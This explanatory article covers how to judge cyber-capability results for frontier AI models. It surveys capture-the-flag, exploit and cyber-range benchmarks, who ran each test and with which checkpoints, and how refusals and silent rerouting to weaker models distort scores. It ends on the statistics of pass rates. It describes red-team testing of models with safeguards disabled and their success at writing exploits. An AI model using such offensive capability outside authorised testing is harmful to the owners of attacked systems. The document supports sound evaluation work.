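# How far to trust cyber-capability results for frontier AI models: developers' own figures, outside tests and studies by one researcher

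## What a cyber-capability result is and who produces one

A cyber-capability result is a measure of how well an AI model can hack: find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, or move through a computer network without permission. The models are mostly general-purpose large language models, not specialized hacking tools. A result is usually the number of tasks the model solved out of the total, and it holds only for the tasks, tools and limits of that test. It is self-reported if the company that built the model measured and published it, and independent if anyone else ran the test. How independent it is depends on who paid for the test, who granted access and who chose the conditions.

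A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, an exploit is code that uses it, and a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. A hardened system is one whose owners have added extra defences.

### Kinds of test

The simplest kind is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle that a model solves by recovering a hidden string of text, the flag. A program can grade it, since the string is either right or wrong. Cybench, an academic set, has 40 such puzzles in six categories, including cryptography and forensics, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026*. The first people to solve them took between two minutes and almost 25 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses a suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among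 strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A good score shows that a model can apply particular skills to self-contained problems. AISI cautions in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that its narrow tasks cover only some of the abilities a real attack requires.

Other tests use documented flaws in real software. The model gets the flawed program and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 such flaws in the engines that run JavaScript inside web browsers. The grader runs the model's input on both the flawed and repaired versions. Success shows that a model can navigate a large body of real code, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have discovered the flaw first. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* notes that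 when a flaw's cause and repair are public, success can reflect recall as well as reasoning.

Developing an exploit is a further step, in which the model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in one browser engine and awards credit for each of 16 stages that the model reaches, pooled over five attempts. ExploitGym has 869 challenges and gives no credit for partial progress, and a judge also checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench and, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a summary of the launch figures, 42.4% on ExploitGym. Both scores measure exploit development by the same model, and either one alone would be misleading.

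A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. Unlike short puzzles, ranges test whether a model can plan, keep track of what it has learned and recover from dead ends over many hours. No human team has defended AISI's ranges, so an attack that succeeds on one might fail against an alert security team.

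Some testers now give models real products with no planted flaw and no hint about where to look. Irregular's FrontierCyber does this with phones, databases and web services. It comes closest to what an attacker faces, but nobody knows beforehand how hard a given challenge is, so Irregular estimates the difficulty and corrects the estimate after seeing how the models did.

### One attempt, from prompt to grade

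One example is a single attempt on Zero Energy, a range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI reported on OpenAI models that ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. These safeguards are the refusal training and filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks.

A model on its own only reads and writes text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop. In AISI's test, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the starting prompt gave the models only an objective (administrative control of the research part of the network), and they began on a machine with network access but no login credentials. In a typical scaffold, the model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output,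 and the model reads the output and writes the next command. The loop continues until the model reaches the goal, gives up or exhausts its token budget, the most text it may read and write in one attempt. (A token is a short chunk of text, on average somewhat less than a word.) GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, whereas AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on its narrow tasks.

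The tester then grades the attempt. On Zero Energy, the flag that proved success was a secret belonging to an administrator account. A careful tester also has somebody read the transcript, the full record of what the model read, wrote and did, because only the transcript shows how the model reached the flag.

All of this describes one attempt, which AISI repeated from a fresh start. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with one more run lost to an infrastructure fault. The setup is everything in a test apart from the model (scaffold, prompts, budget, tools, tasks, grader), and it can contain mistakes. Here, a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the 12 out of 12 result applies to an attacker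 who already has some access.

### Pass rates and time horizons

Testers repeat attempts because a model can fail a task once and solve it on the next try. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was 88.0% on SRE-Bench, a set of tasks in analysing software without its source code. Its pass@4 was 99.2%.

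The gap can be much wider. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, and at least one success on nine of the ten. Both figures are correct, and a headline may use either. Pass@k is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, and pass@1 for one who would be exposed by a single failure.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For example, AISI says that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, if it had 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks were like those in AISI's suite. The model itself may take more or less than 16 minutes. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest,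 so the 16-minute figure is partly guesswork.

### Who produces the figures

Developers have access to a model before anyone else. They can test unreleased checkpoints (saved versions of a model, which can differ in ability even under the same name) with the safeguards off and with as many tokens as they are willing to pay for. However, they can't provide an independent assessment of their own models.

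Contracted testers are partly independent of the developer. Irregular, a security company that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, tested GPT-6 Astra on its own tasks. Such a firm can test a model before release with problems the developer did not write, but its client decides how much access it gets.

Government institutes are in a similar position but have more standing. The UK's AISI dates from 2023 and gets access to models before launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Its American counterpart is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July 2026 the two published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes can draw on national security expertise that no company has, but they may not get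 enough time for testing. In separate work on whether people can monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, AISI had limited time for testing and did not complete part of its plan.

Academic benchmark authors publish tasks that anyone can rerun, which makes their results much easier to check. However, they mostly have access to publicly sold models with safeguards in place, and they cannot keep public tasks out of the next model's training data. Irregular notes in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that some older models' Cybench scores fell after adjustment for this contamination.

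Companies with a product to sell can put a lot of work into scaffolds and try them on live systems, but they can seldom separate the model's contribution from the product's. XBOW, which is developing an automated penetration-testing system, reports that its agent took first place in HackerOne's ranking of security researchers, a result that XBOW's software and a model produced together.

Researchers working alone can use released models and public tasks. A dozen attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per attempt on the Zero Energy cyber range would total about $2,000, so running costs need not stop them. But they don't have access to a range like Zero Energy, which took AISI five months to design, build and secure, or to a version of the model without safeguards.

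### A decision that rests on such figures

Developers use these results to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and who may use it. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches Critical, the top level, in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them across many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only the goal.

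On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it classed Astra as Critical, the first of its models to get there, and it repeated the classing in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) at the launch two days later. The evidence was of uneven quality, as OpenAI partly acknowledged:

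- The perfect score on ExploitBench may owe something to memory. In one task Astra failed with the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that.
- On a replacement set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, noze gives 39.0%, against 11.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.
- OpenAI's own experts set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, supervising only for safety and validation. It broke the browser after 29 hours, though on a build that turned out to lack some protections, and needed 12 more for the official release. The operating system took it under 12 hours.
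- Irregular counted 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no success against a fully hardened target.

The benchmarks establish a large jump over the previous model, but none of them measures exactly what the threshold describes. The evidence that the model meets the threshold comes from expert-led tests, which OpenAI ran itself on two kinds of target. OpenAI had good reason to withhold the product names, since the systems were unpatched, but outsiders cannot repeat the work without them. The only independent result in the list supports the same conclusion, though more cautiously for hardened systems. Classing the model as "Critical" looks reasonable as a precaution, since wrongly clearing such a model would do more harm than wrongly restricting it, but the measurements behind the label were weaker than it suggests. AISI's Zero Energy result, three months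 later, is more direct evidence on the second condition, though it came from a simulated network with no human defenders.

Because of this classification, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, strengthened its safeguards and at first limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks.

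Defenders also act on the figures. After the Zero Energy test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take legacy systems offline and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Peter Haigh, a senior official there, added that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

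### How quickly tests saturate

A test saturates when the best models score so close to full marks that it can no longer distinguish between them. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index, reports that the best model solved 93% of Cybench tasks without guidance, up from 15% in 2024. This was the steepest rise among the agent benchmarks in the chapter. It also reports that, across AI generally, tests meant to last for years stay useful for only months.

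In July 2026 Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater of Armadin, which sells AI-driven security testing, as saying that the company's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Slater has a commercial interest in the claim, and the agents had extra training and human expertise behind them. But developers and institutes, which have different interests, have also found tests too easy for new models. OpenAI dropped two of its older cyber tests before assessing Astra because they were saturated. AISI can calculate time horizons for the newest models only by capping them at 2.5 million tokens, because without the cap they succeed too often for the calculation to work. AISI had also expected Zero Energy to defeat every model released in 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try.

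A near-perfect score is therefore a lower bound on ability. Irregular argues that saturated suites still have uses, such as comparing smaller models or catching a loss of ability between versions. If the tasks are replaced, scores on the new set are not directly comparable with scores on the old one. FrontierCyber's targets are real products that change with every update, so Irregular accepts a comparison between two models only if both ran on the same snapshot of the suite at the same time.

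## Find out who ran the test and which model they reached

Few cyber results are purely self-reported or purely independent. A university may write the tasks while the developer runs the model, or a government institute may run everything on a version that the developer chose to lend. Six questions place a result between the extremes:

- Who chose the tasks?
- Who ran the model?
- Who graded the attempts?
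- Who paid?
- Who could stop publication?
- What does the tester sell?

Of these questions, who ran the model matters most, because whoever runs it decides how many attempts to make, which version to use, and which attempts to show anyone else. Who graded the results matters less when the grader is a program that others can rerun. Free model credits are a weaker reason for doubt than a paid contract, since the tester has them whatever the score.

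In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported three results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that their employer, Anthropic, had withheld from general release. The results are at different points on the scale.

SCONE-bench is the closest to self-reporting. It measures how much money a model can steal in simulation from smart contracts (programs that hold funds on a blockchain). Anthropic developed it with its own fellows and MATS, a research training programme. Anthropic also ran the models and published the total of $35 million from 12 contracts. Outsiders can repeat the test on models they can access, because Anthropic released the software and data.

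Four universities and research institutes built ExploitGym, with contributions from security researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.6. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr helped write both ExploitGym and Anthropic's post.

ExploitBench is the most independent of the three, though less so than its authors first claimed.

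### ExploitBench, question by question

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tested nine models on 41 known, patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Seunghyun Lee is a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University who topped the Chrome bug-bounty ranking in 2024 and 2025, and David Brumley is a professor there. They started from an existing list of V8 flaws that people had exploited and left out those that need software outside the engine, so it would have been hard to pick flaws to suit one model.

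Programs inside the engine do the grading, with no human or AI judge. For the harder stages, the grader sets a fresh random challenge and runs the exploit three times with a different memory layout each time. It gives credit only if the exploit works in all three rounds. The same exploit should therefore get the same grade whoever runs the grader.

Accounts conflict over who ran the models. In the paper's ethics statement, dated 15 May, Lee and Brumley wrote that Anthropic had supplied credits but had "no involvement in the measurements themselves". A week later, Cheng and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had run all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to the authors for verification. On the benchmark's website, Lee and Brumley agree with Anthropic. They say they had no access to Mythos Preview, so Anthropic ran their software on its own infrastructure, and they "audited,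 reproduced and manually verified" the results.

This second account is almost certainly right, because both parties give it in some detail. If so, the ethics statement is wrong for four of the nine models. The account also fits a footnote in the paper, according to which the Claude models had five attempts at each flaw and the others had three. Lee and Brumley counted only the attempts numbered one to three. This was sensible because it stopped anyone from choosing the best three.

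Without the model, Lee and Brumley could only have "reproduced" the results by replaying the exploits. That is strong evidence for the successes, since an exploit either works on the real engine or doesn't, but it can't establish which checkpoint wrote the exploit or whether anyone helped. Transcripts offer evidence about whether anyone helped, but Lee and Brumley have published them only for the public models, so outsiders have to rely on their reading of the rest.

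The published audit, an automatic search of the records for cheating and faults, also has a gap. The paper gives audit figures for 615 attempts under the main scaffold, but nine models with three attempts at each of 41 flaws would make 1,107. Five models would make exactly 615, and five of the nine came from companies other than Anthropic. The published figures therefore seem to leave out the Claude attempts, although the authors state on the website that they audited those too.

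Anthropic and OpenAI each funded the tests of their own models with free credits. The paper mentions a collaboration agreement with Anthropic but doesn't give its terms, so whether Anthropic had a veto is unclear. Lee and Brumley state that no outside party influenced the results. Anthropic had little need for a formal veto because it could have withheld the attempts. However, it shared results for weak models as well as strong ones (Claude Haiku 4.5 never got beyond triggering a flaw), which makes selective reporting less likely. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome a high score for Mythos Preview, because it had cited the model's skill at exploits when it restricted the release.

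What the tester sells matters too. Brumley is also chief AI and science officer at Bugcrowd, a security company that builds training environments in which AI models practise hacking. Bugcrowd used the launch announcement to advertise these environments to AI developers as the way to climb the ladder that ExploitBench measures. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026), Brumley called ExploitBench "the first independent benchmark" of its kind.

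Bugcrowd gains if developers try to improve their exploit scores, whichever model leads. This interest is unlikely to bias the ranking, but claims about how impressive the models are need checking. For example, Bugcrowd announced that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model on general sale, had bypassed V8's sandbox (a barrier that confines the damage a flaw can do) for around 50% of the flaws, but the benchmark's leaderboard shows 10 of 41, or 24%, under the most favourable scaffold. Brumley himself was more careful at the conference, where he warned against extending the results from one heavily audited browser engine to web applications.

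The leaderboard contains two grades of evidence. Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 themselves, so its scores are close to fully independent. The developer ran Mythos Preview and outsiders checked the output, which is better than a self-reported result but requires more trust in the developer than the GPT-5.5 scores do.

### Why the quoted scores differ

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 out of 16 and reached the top tier on 21 flaws, while GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 and reached it on two. The paper puts the top-tier count at 18 for Mythos Preview and gives both none and one for GPT-5.5 in different places. Most of the difference between the article and the paper comes from the scaffold, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other.

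Lee and Brumley used the same plain runner for every model. They then repeated the test with nudges, automatic messages that tell a stalled model to submit what it has or to keep working. GPT-5.5 was the only model they also ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the table, full code execution means the exploit ran code of the attacker's choosing inside the engine.

| Model and scaffold | Average stages reached (of 16) | Flaws with full code execution (of 41) | Cost |
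|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, plain runner | 9.55 | 18 | $25,083 |
| Mythos Preview, runner with nudges | 9.90 | 16 | $36,428 |
| GPT-5.5, plain runner | 3.76 | 0 | $6,322 |
| GPT-5.5, runner with nudges | 4.44 | 0 | $8,224 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 4.30 | 1 | $1,255 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex with nudges | 5.51 | 2 | $3,075 |

The figure of 21, which appears in no row, counts every flaw that Mythos Preview exploited on the plain runner, with nudges, or both. The Decoder and Infosecurity Magazine both gave it as the result with nudges, which is actually 16, and described the nudges as human hints, although no human took part. The second flaw credited to GPT-5.5 comes from Codex with nudges, a combination missing from the May version of the paper. The leaderboard also puts GPT-5.5 in the top tier for one flaw on the plain runner, because that tier includes taking control of the program's execution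 without yet running any code.

The popular comparison of 9.90 with 5.51 therefore compares Mythos Preview on the shared runner with another model in its maker's own tool. Under the same conditions, the gap is wider, at 9.90 against 4.44 with nudges and 9.55 against 3.76 without. Mythos Preview was still far ahead, and the press coverage if anything understated its lead.

The choice of rows makes the cost comparison misleading. The Decoder compared $36,428 for 122 Mythos Preview attempts (one is missing) with $3,075 for 123 GPT-5.5 attempts, and called GPT-5.5 about twelve times cheaper. On the same runner with nudges, GPT-5.5 cost $8,224, which reduces the ratio to about 4.4. Lee and Brumley also estimated the Mythos Preview costs from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, rather than taking them from bills.

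The leaderboard lists Mythos Preview with nudges at 69%, but its score of 9.90 out of 16 is 62%. *ExploitBench*, a page by the AI research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes the percentage as an average across attempts, which would fit 62%. The 69% apparently counts a stage as reached if any of the three attempts reached it. GPT-6 Astra's 100% pooled five attempts, giving the model two more chances at every stage, so it isn't directly comparable with either percentage.

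### Refusals that look like inability

A lone researcher, unlike developers and government institutes, usually has to test a model with its safeguards on. If the grader checks only whether the model reached the goal, a refusal scores zero, like a failure, and the researcher may report that a capable model can't do the task.

Lee and Brumley avoided most of this by enrolling in OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for security researchers. They warn that some models are likely to refuse the benchmark on an ordinary account. The main experiments in *ExploitGym* were also run under trusted-access programmes, with safeguards disabled. Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. If someone repeated the experiments on a standard account and got far fewer, they would learn little about either model's ability.

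Refusals in plain words are easy to find by searching the transcripts. It is harder to notice when the provider's system responds to a cyber request by passing it to a different, usually weaker, model without notice, because the transcript then looks as if the requested model tried and failed. In their audit, Lee and Brumley compare the model that answered with the one they requested and exclude any attempt where the two differ. This check takes little effort, and a lone researcher could copy it wherever the provider returns the model's name.

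Their data also give a rough upper limit on how often approved users met refusals. The audit of 615 attempts raised 444 medium-severity warnings, and 429 of those concerned exploits with fixed memory addresses, which the grader rejects anyway. The only other medium-severity check listed on the website searches for refusal language, so that check raised at most 15 warnings, about one for every 41 attempts. Harmless phrases may have triggered some of those. Lee and Brumley did not repeat the test on ordinary accounts, so the limit applies only to approved users, and it is not known how many points others would lose to refusals.

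A researcher without special access can reduce the distortion from refusals by counting them separately. Suppose a model faces 100 tasks, solves 45, fails 30 and refuses 25. The raw score is 45%, but the model could have solved between 45 and 70 tasks if it had refused none. Dropping the refused tasks gives 45 out of 75, or 60%, which is right only if the model would have solved the refused tasks as often as the others. That is doubtful, since safeguards probably react most to serious attacks, which also tend to be harder. A range of 45% to 70% is therefore more accurate than either single score, but readers can calculate it only if the researcher publishes all three counts.

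The 45% is still useful for judging what an ordinary customer can get from the released product. It doesn't measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole its weights (the files that make up the trained model).

"Safeguards off" is ambiguous. In an account of incidents during its cyber evaluations, Anthropic said the models had run without the usual misuse filters and monitoring but had kept their safety training. The company sometimes tests separate "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. A model that keeps its safety training may still refuse requests, so two testers who both report disabled safeguards may have tested models that behave differently.

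### Models that outsiders cannot reach

Lee and Brumley made their test easy to repeat. The code, the tasks and the transcripts of the public models are available, and a full set of GPT-5.5 attempts in Codex cost $1,255. A separate repository, *ExploitBench*, packages all 41 tasks for Inspect AI, a widely used framework for running evaluations, and includes a configuration close to the original setup. A small team with the right account could check the GPT-5.5 figures in a few days.

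None of this helps with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic released it only through Project Glasswing. Even the benchmark's designers had to send their test to the company. Developers generally restrict models that look dangerous, so the fewest people can check the claims with the largest consequences. There may be good security reasons for the restriction, but they don't make the claims better supported. Until somebody outside the company has run the model, a claim about it should count as self-reported, or as developer-run and outsider-checked if a third party has replayed the results.

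Results on older models also become impossible to replicate directly once the developer withdraws the model or puts a new version behind the same name. Lee and Brumley froze each target at the flawed version of V8 and fixed the date of every supporting package, so that somebody who rebuilds a task years later gets the same task. But nobody outside the developer can freeze a model that runs only on the developer's servers. Even a model's full name may not identify which version a tester reached, since Mythos Preview had two checkpoints.

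Once a hosted model is withdrawn, its successes are easier to check than its failures. Anyone can replay a saved exploit on the frozen target, but no one can retry a failed task with more attempts or a better scaffold, so an old finding that the model was unable to do something can no longer be tested. Claims about progress also become harder to check, because comparing two generations under one setup requires both models. Researchers who expect others to repeat their work can use a model with downloadable weights for at least part of it and keep a copy. With a hosted model, they can record the exact version identifier and the dates of the attempts.

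### Score-collecting sites

Many readers first see these figures on a site that collects scores from elsewhere. LLM Stats' *CyBench* ranks two models on Cybench, the academic puzzle set, with Mythos Preview at 100% and xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking at 39%. It lists both results as self-reported and neither as verified. The site ran neither test, so the two models may not have been tested under the same rules.

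The copying also loses detail. *Claude Mythos cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), a personal blog post that relays Anthropic's figures, specifies that the 100% score on Cybench covers 35 of the 40 puzzles, with ten attempts at each. The difference probably matters little for a model this strong, and Anthropic itself considered the test no longer informative. But a reader who saw only "100% on Cybench" could unknowingly compare it with a score from all 40 puzzles.

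Incomplete coverage can be just as misleading. LLM Stats' *ExploitBench* page, as updated in June 2026, had one entry, a self-reported 78% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The benchmark's own leaderboard had 20 rows, including the GPT-5.5 results that Lee and Brumley measured themselves. Anyone who checked only LLM Stats would have concluded that ExploitBench had no independent results.

Epoch AI says it takes its ExploitBench figures from the public leaderboard. Its chart, the leaderboard and the two news reports therefore all give the same measurement, so their agreement isn't evidence that the measurement is right. Counting separate measurements requires tracing each figure back to the people who ran the model.

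Who ran the tests also matters when a report combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* brought together about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development. That many benchmarks are much better evidence than one, because a quirk in a single benchmark can't explain all the results. But they don't guard against mistakes or bias by whoever ran the model, and Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and SCONE-bench.

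## Work out how much of the score is chance

Even when an independent tester runs the right version of a model, part of the score is luck, and repeating the test would probably give a different score. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so the same model can find a flaw on one attempt and miss it on the next. The tasks are also a sample of those the tester might have used, and another set of the same kind would contain more or fewer that suit the model. Running each task more times averages out the differences between attempts, but the tester needs more tasks to reduce the luck in which ones were chosen.

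### Attempts and tasks

Suppose a test has m tasks and the model makes n attempts at each. On any given task the model has some chance of success, p, which the tester can only estimate. B is the variance of these chances between tasks, so it is large when the model finds some tasks easy and others nearly impossible. W is the variance between attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. For a single task it equals p(1 − p), which is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails and largest when p is one half. The variance of the mean score is

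B/m + W/(mn)

The standard error, the square root of this variance, is roughly how far a score typically falls from the value that unlimited testing would give.

If a model has a 0.9 chance of solving each of 20 tasks and a 0.1 chance of solving each of 20 others, its average chance is 0.5. Every task is 0.4 away from that average, so B is 0.4 squared, or 0.16. W is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, for every task. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three ways of running the test. The last column leaves out B because the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty if the tester only wants to know how the model does on these particular tasks.

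| Tasks | Attempts at each | Total attempts | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

With one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way. Making five attempts at each task, 200 in all, narrows the margin only to about 13 points. No number of attempts at the same 40 tasks could bring it below 12, because repeated attempts don't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which tasks were chosen. Making one attempt at each of 200 different tasks instead cuts it to 7 points.

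*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to recommend running as many tasks as possible, with few attempts at each, until the tasks run out. That is right if attempts are the main expense. In cyber testing, the tasks often cost far more, since a range like Zero Energy takes months to build while an attempt on it costs hundreds of dollars. Testers then usually make more attempts at the tasks they already have, which is reasonable as long as the published margin of error reflects the small number of tasks.

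Many published margins don't. A common mistake is to treat 40 tasks with five attempts each as 200 independent results, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points instead of 6.7. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake themselves in a simpler formula earlier in the same paper. A tester can avoid it without estimating B and W separately:

1. Calculate the share of successful attempts for each task.
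2. Take the standard deviation of those shares.
3. Divide it by the square root of the number of tasks.

The result covers both sources of chance, because the shares differ partly through difficulty and partly through luck on the attempts.

Even this margin assumes that the tasks are independent samples of the kind of work the reader cares about. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench come from one browser engine, so a model that is unusually good at exploiting that engine would do well on many of them at once. The margin therefore applies to flaws in that engine and may be much too narrow for software in general.

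### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Extra attempts help much more when you compare two models on the same fixed set of tasks. An unusually hard set lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference between them largely cancels out. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the models' inconsistency from one attempt to the next, and more attempts reduce that uncertainty.

If two models are both about as inconsistent as the one in the example, the standard error of the difference between their scores on the 40 tasks is 6.7 points with one attempt per task and 3.0 with five. A ten-point lead is therefore 1.5 standard errors with one attempt, which could easily be luck, and more than three with five, which would be hard to attribute to luck. If the testers had given each model a different set of 40 tasks, the standard error would be 9.4 points even with five attempts per task.

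The cancellation is only partial if the models are good at different things. If one is better at cryptography and the other at web applications, a set with more cryptography tasks would change the gap. To generalise beyond the 40 tasks, a tester should calculate the difference between the two models' scores on each task and find the standard error of those differences as described above.

If each model attempts each task only once, a tester can compare two models with McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that both solved or both failed. If x is the number of tasks only the first model solved and y the number only the second solved, the test statistic is (|x − y| − 1)²/(x + y). Suppose the first model solves 22 of 40 tasks and the second solves 16 of those 22. Then x is 6, y is 0 and the statistic is 4.2, which gives a p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were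 really equal) of about 0.04. A test that ignored the pairing and compared only the totals would give about 0.26. Publishing results task by task is worthwhile because readers can't recover the pairing from two totals.

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, compared AI systems at diagnosing software failures, a different task from hacking that involves similar work with tools. On 90 shared cases, one method's lead of 5.9 points was not statistically significant. The models fell into a stronger and a weaker group. With one irregular model left out, 12 of 13 comparisons between the groups were significant, but only one of nine within a group was. A benchmark with fewer tasks, such as Cybench with 40, will generally be worse at separating models of similar strength.

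### How inconsistent models are in practice

Government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science measured this inconsistency on hacking tasks in a joint exercise published in January 2026. They were more interested in how to test agents than in how the models scored. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, and the UK's AISI led the one on cybersecurity. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, identified only as E and F, on the 40 Cybench puzzles and 79 easier ones from Intercode, another public set. Each model made ten attempts at every task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The institutes then changed one setting at a time, such as the prompt or the tools.

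On Intercode, model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks (57%), solving them on some attempts and failing on others. Model E had mixed results on 39 (49%). A tester who made only one attempt at each task would have recorded it as solved or unsolved. A model can get mixed results even on tasks it usually solves, so these proportions don't show that the models had even odds on half the tasks. With a 90% chance of success on each attempt, a model will fail at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time.

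Both models did badly on Cybench. In the baseline for the prompt comparison, E averaged 10.5% and F 8.2%. The overall score's standard deviation between runs was up to 3.1 points for E and about 2.4 for F. With that much variation, a single run of each model would put F level or ahead more than a quarter of the time. Averaging ten runs of each reduces that chance to about 3%, but doesn't show that E would lead on other puzzles.

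Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. This roughly matches the formula, in which the part of the standard error that comes from inconsistency shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. Compared with a single attempt, five attempts remove 55% of that part and ten remove 68%. Five is a sensible default for an average score, but far too few for finding out whether a model can occasionally do something it usually fails at.

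The institutes also fitted a statistical model to all the results, with tasks grouped by benchmark. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than anything else they varied. Changing the prompt or removing single tools had no significant effect, and a higher temperature (a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random) lowered the success rate only for model E. The tests used two weak models and short puzzles, so the finding about prompts and tools may not hold for stronger models on long attacks.

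Mustahsan and colleagues at the search company You.com made many more attempts at each task, though their questions required web search and reasoning, not hacking. Most of their models answered each question 64 times. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, B/(B + W), the share of all variation that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0.64 in the 40-task example. On the hardest 26 questions in a set called GAIA, a version of GPT-4o with web search scored 6.6% with a correlation of 0.30, so about 70% of the variation came from differences between attempts at the same question. These figures imply a standard error of about four points for a single run on those same questions, so one run could easily have produced one correct answer (4%) or three (12%).

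Some of that inconsistency may come from the test setup. The team counted any query that took longer than 120 seconds as wrong and used another AI model as the judge, so a slow server or an erratic judge would also have made the results vary. For the simpler tasks, their correlation took 8 to 16 attempts to stabilize, and for the complex ones it took at least 32. This is consistent with the five attempts in the joint exercise, because an average stabilizes in fewer attempts than a measure of how much the results vary.

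Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises with it. Their advice was meant for companies choosing a component for a larger system, where reliability matters. The rule would be a mistake for dangerous capabilities, because a new model can be less predictable than the old one and still plainly more dangerous. Suppose a model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while its successor still always solves the first half and now solves each of the other tasks on half its attempts. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, but the correlation falls from 1 to 0.33.

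### Ten attempts or fewer

Long attacks on cyber ranges are expensive, so testers often report only a handful of attempts at one network. The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable with so few attempts. For a model that failed all ten attempts, it gives a success rate of 0% plus or minus 0, even though ten failures don't prove that success is impossible.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It includes every true success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated at the true rate. If s is the observed share of successes in n attempts and z is 1.96, the interval is

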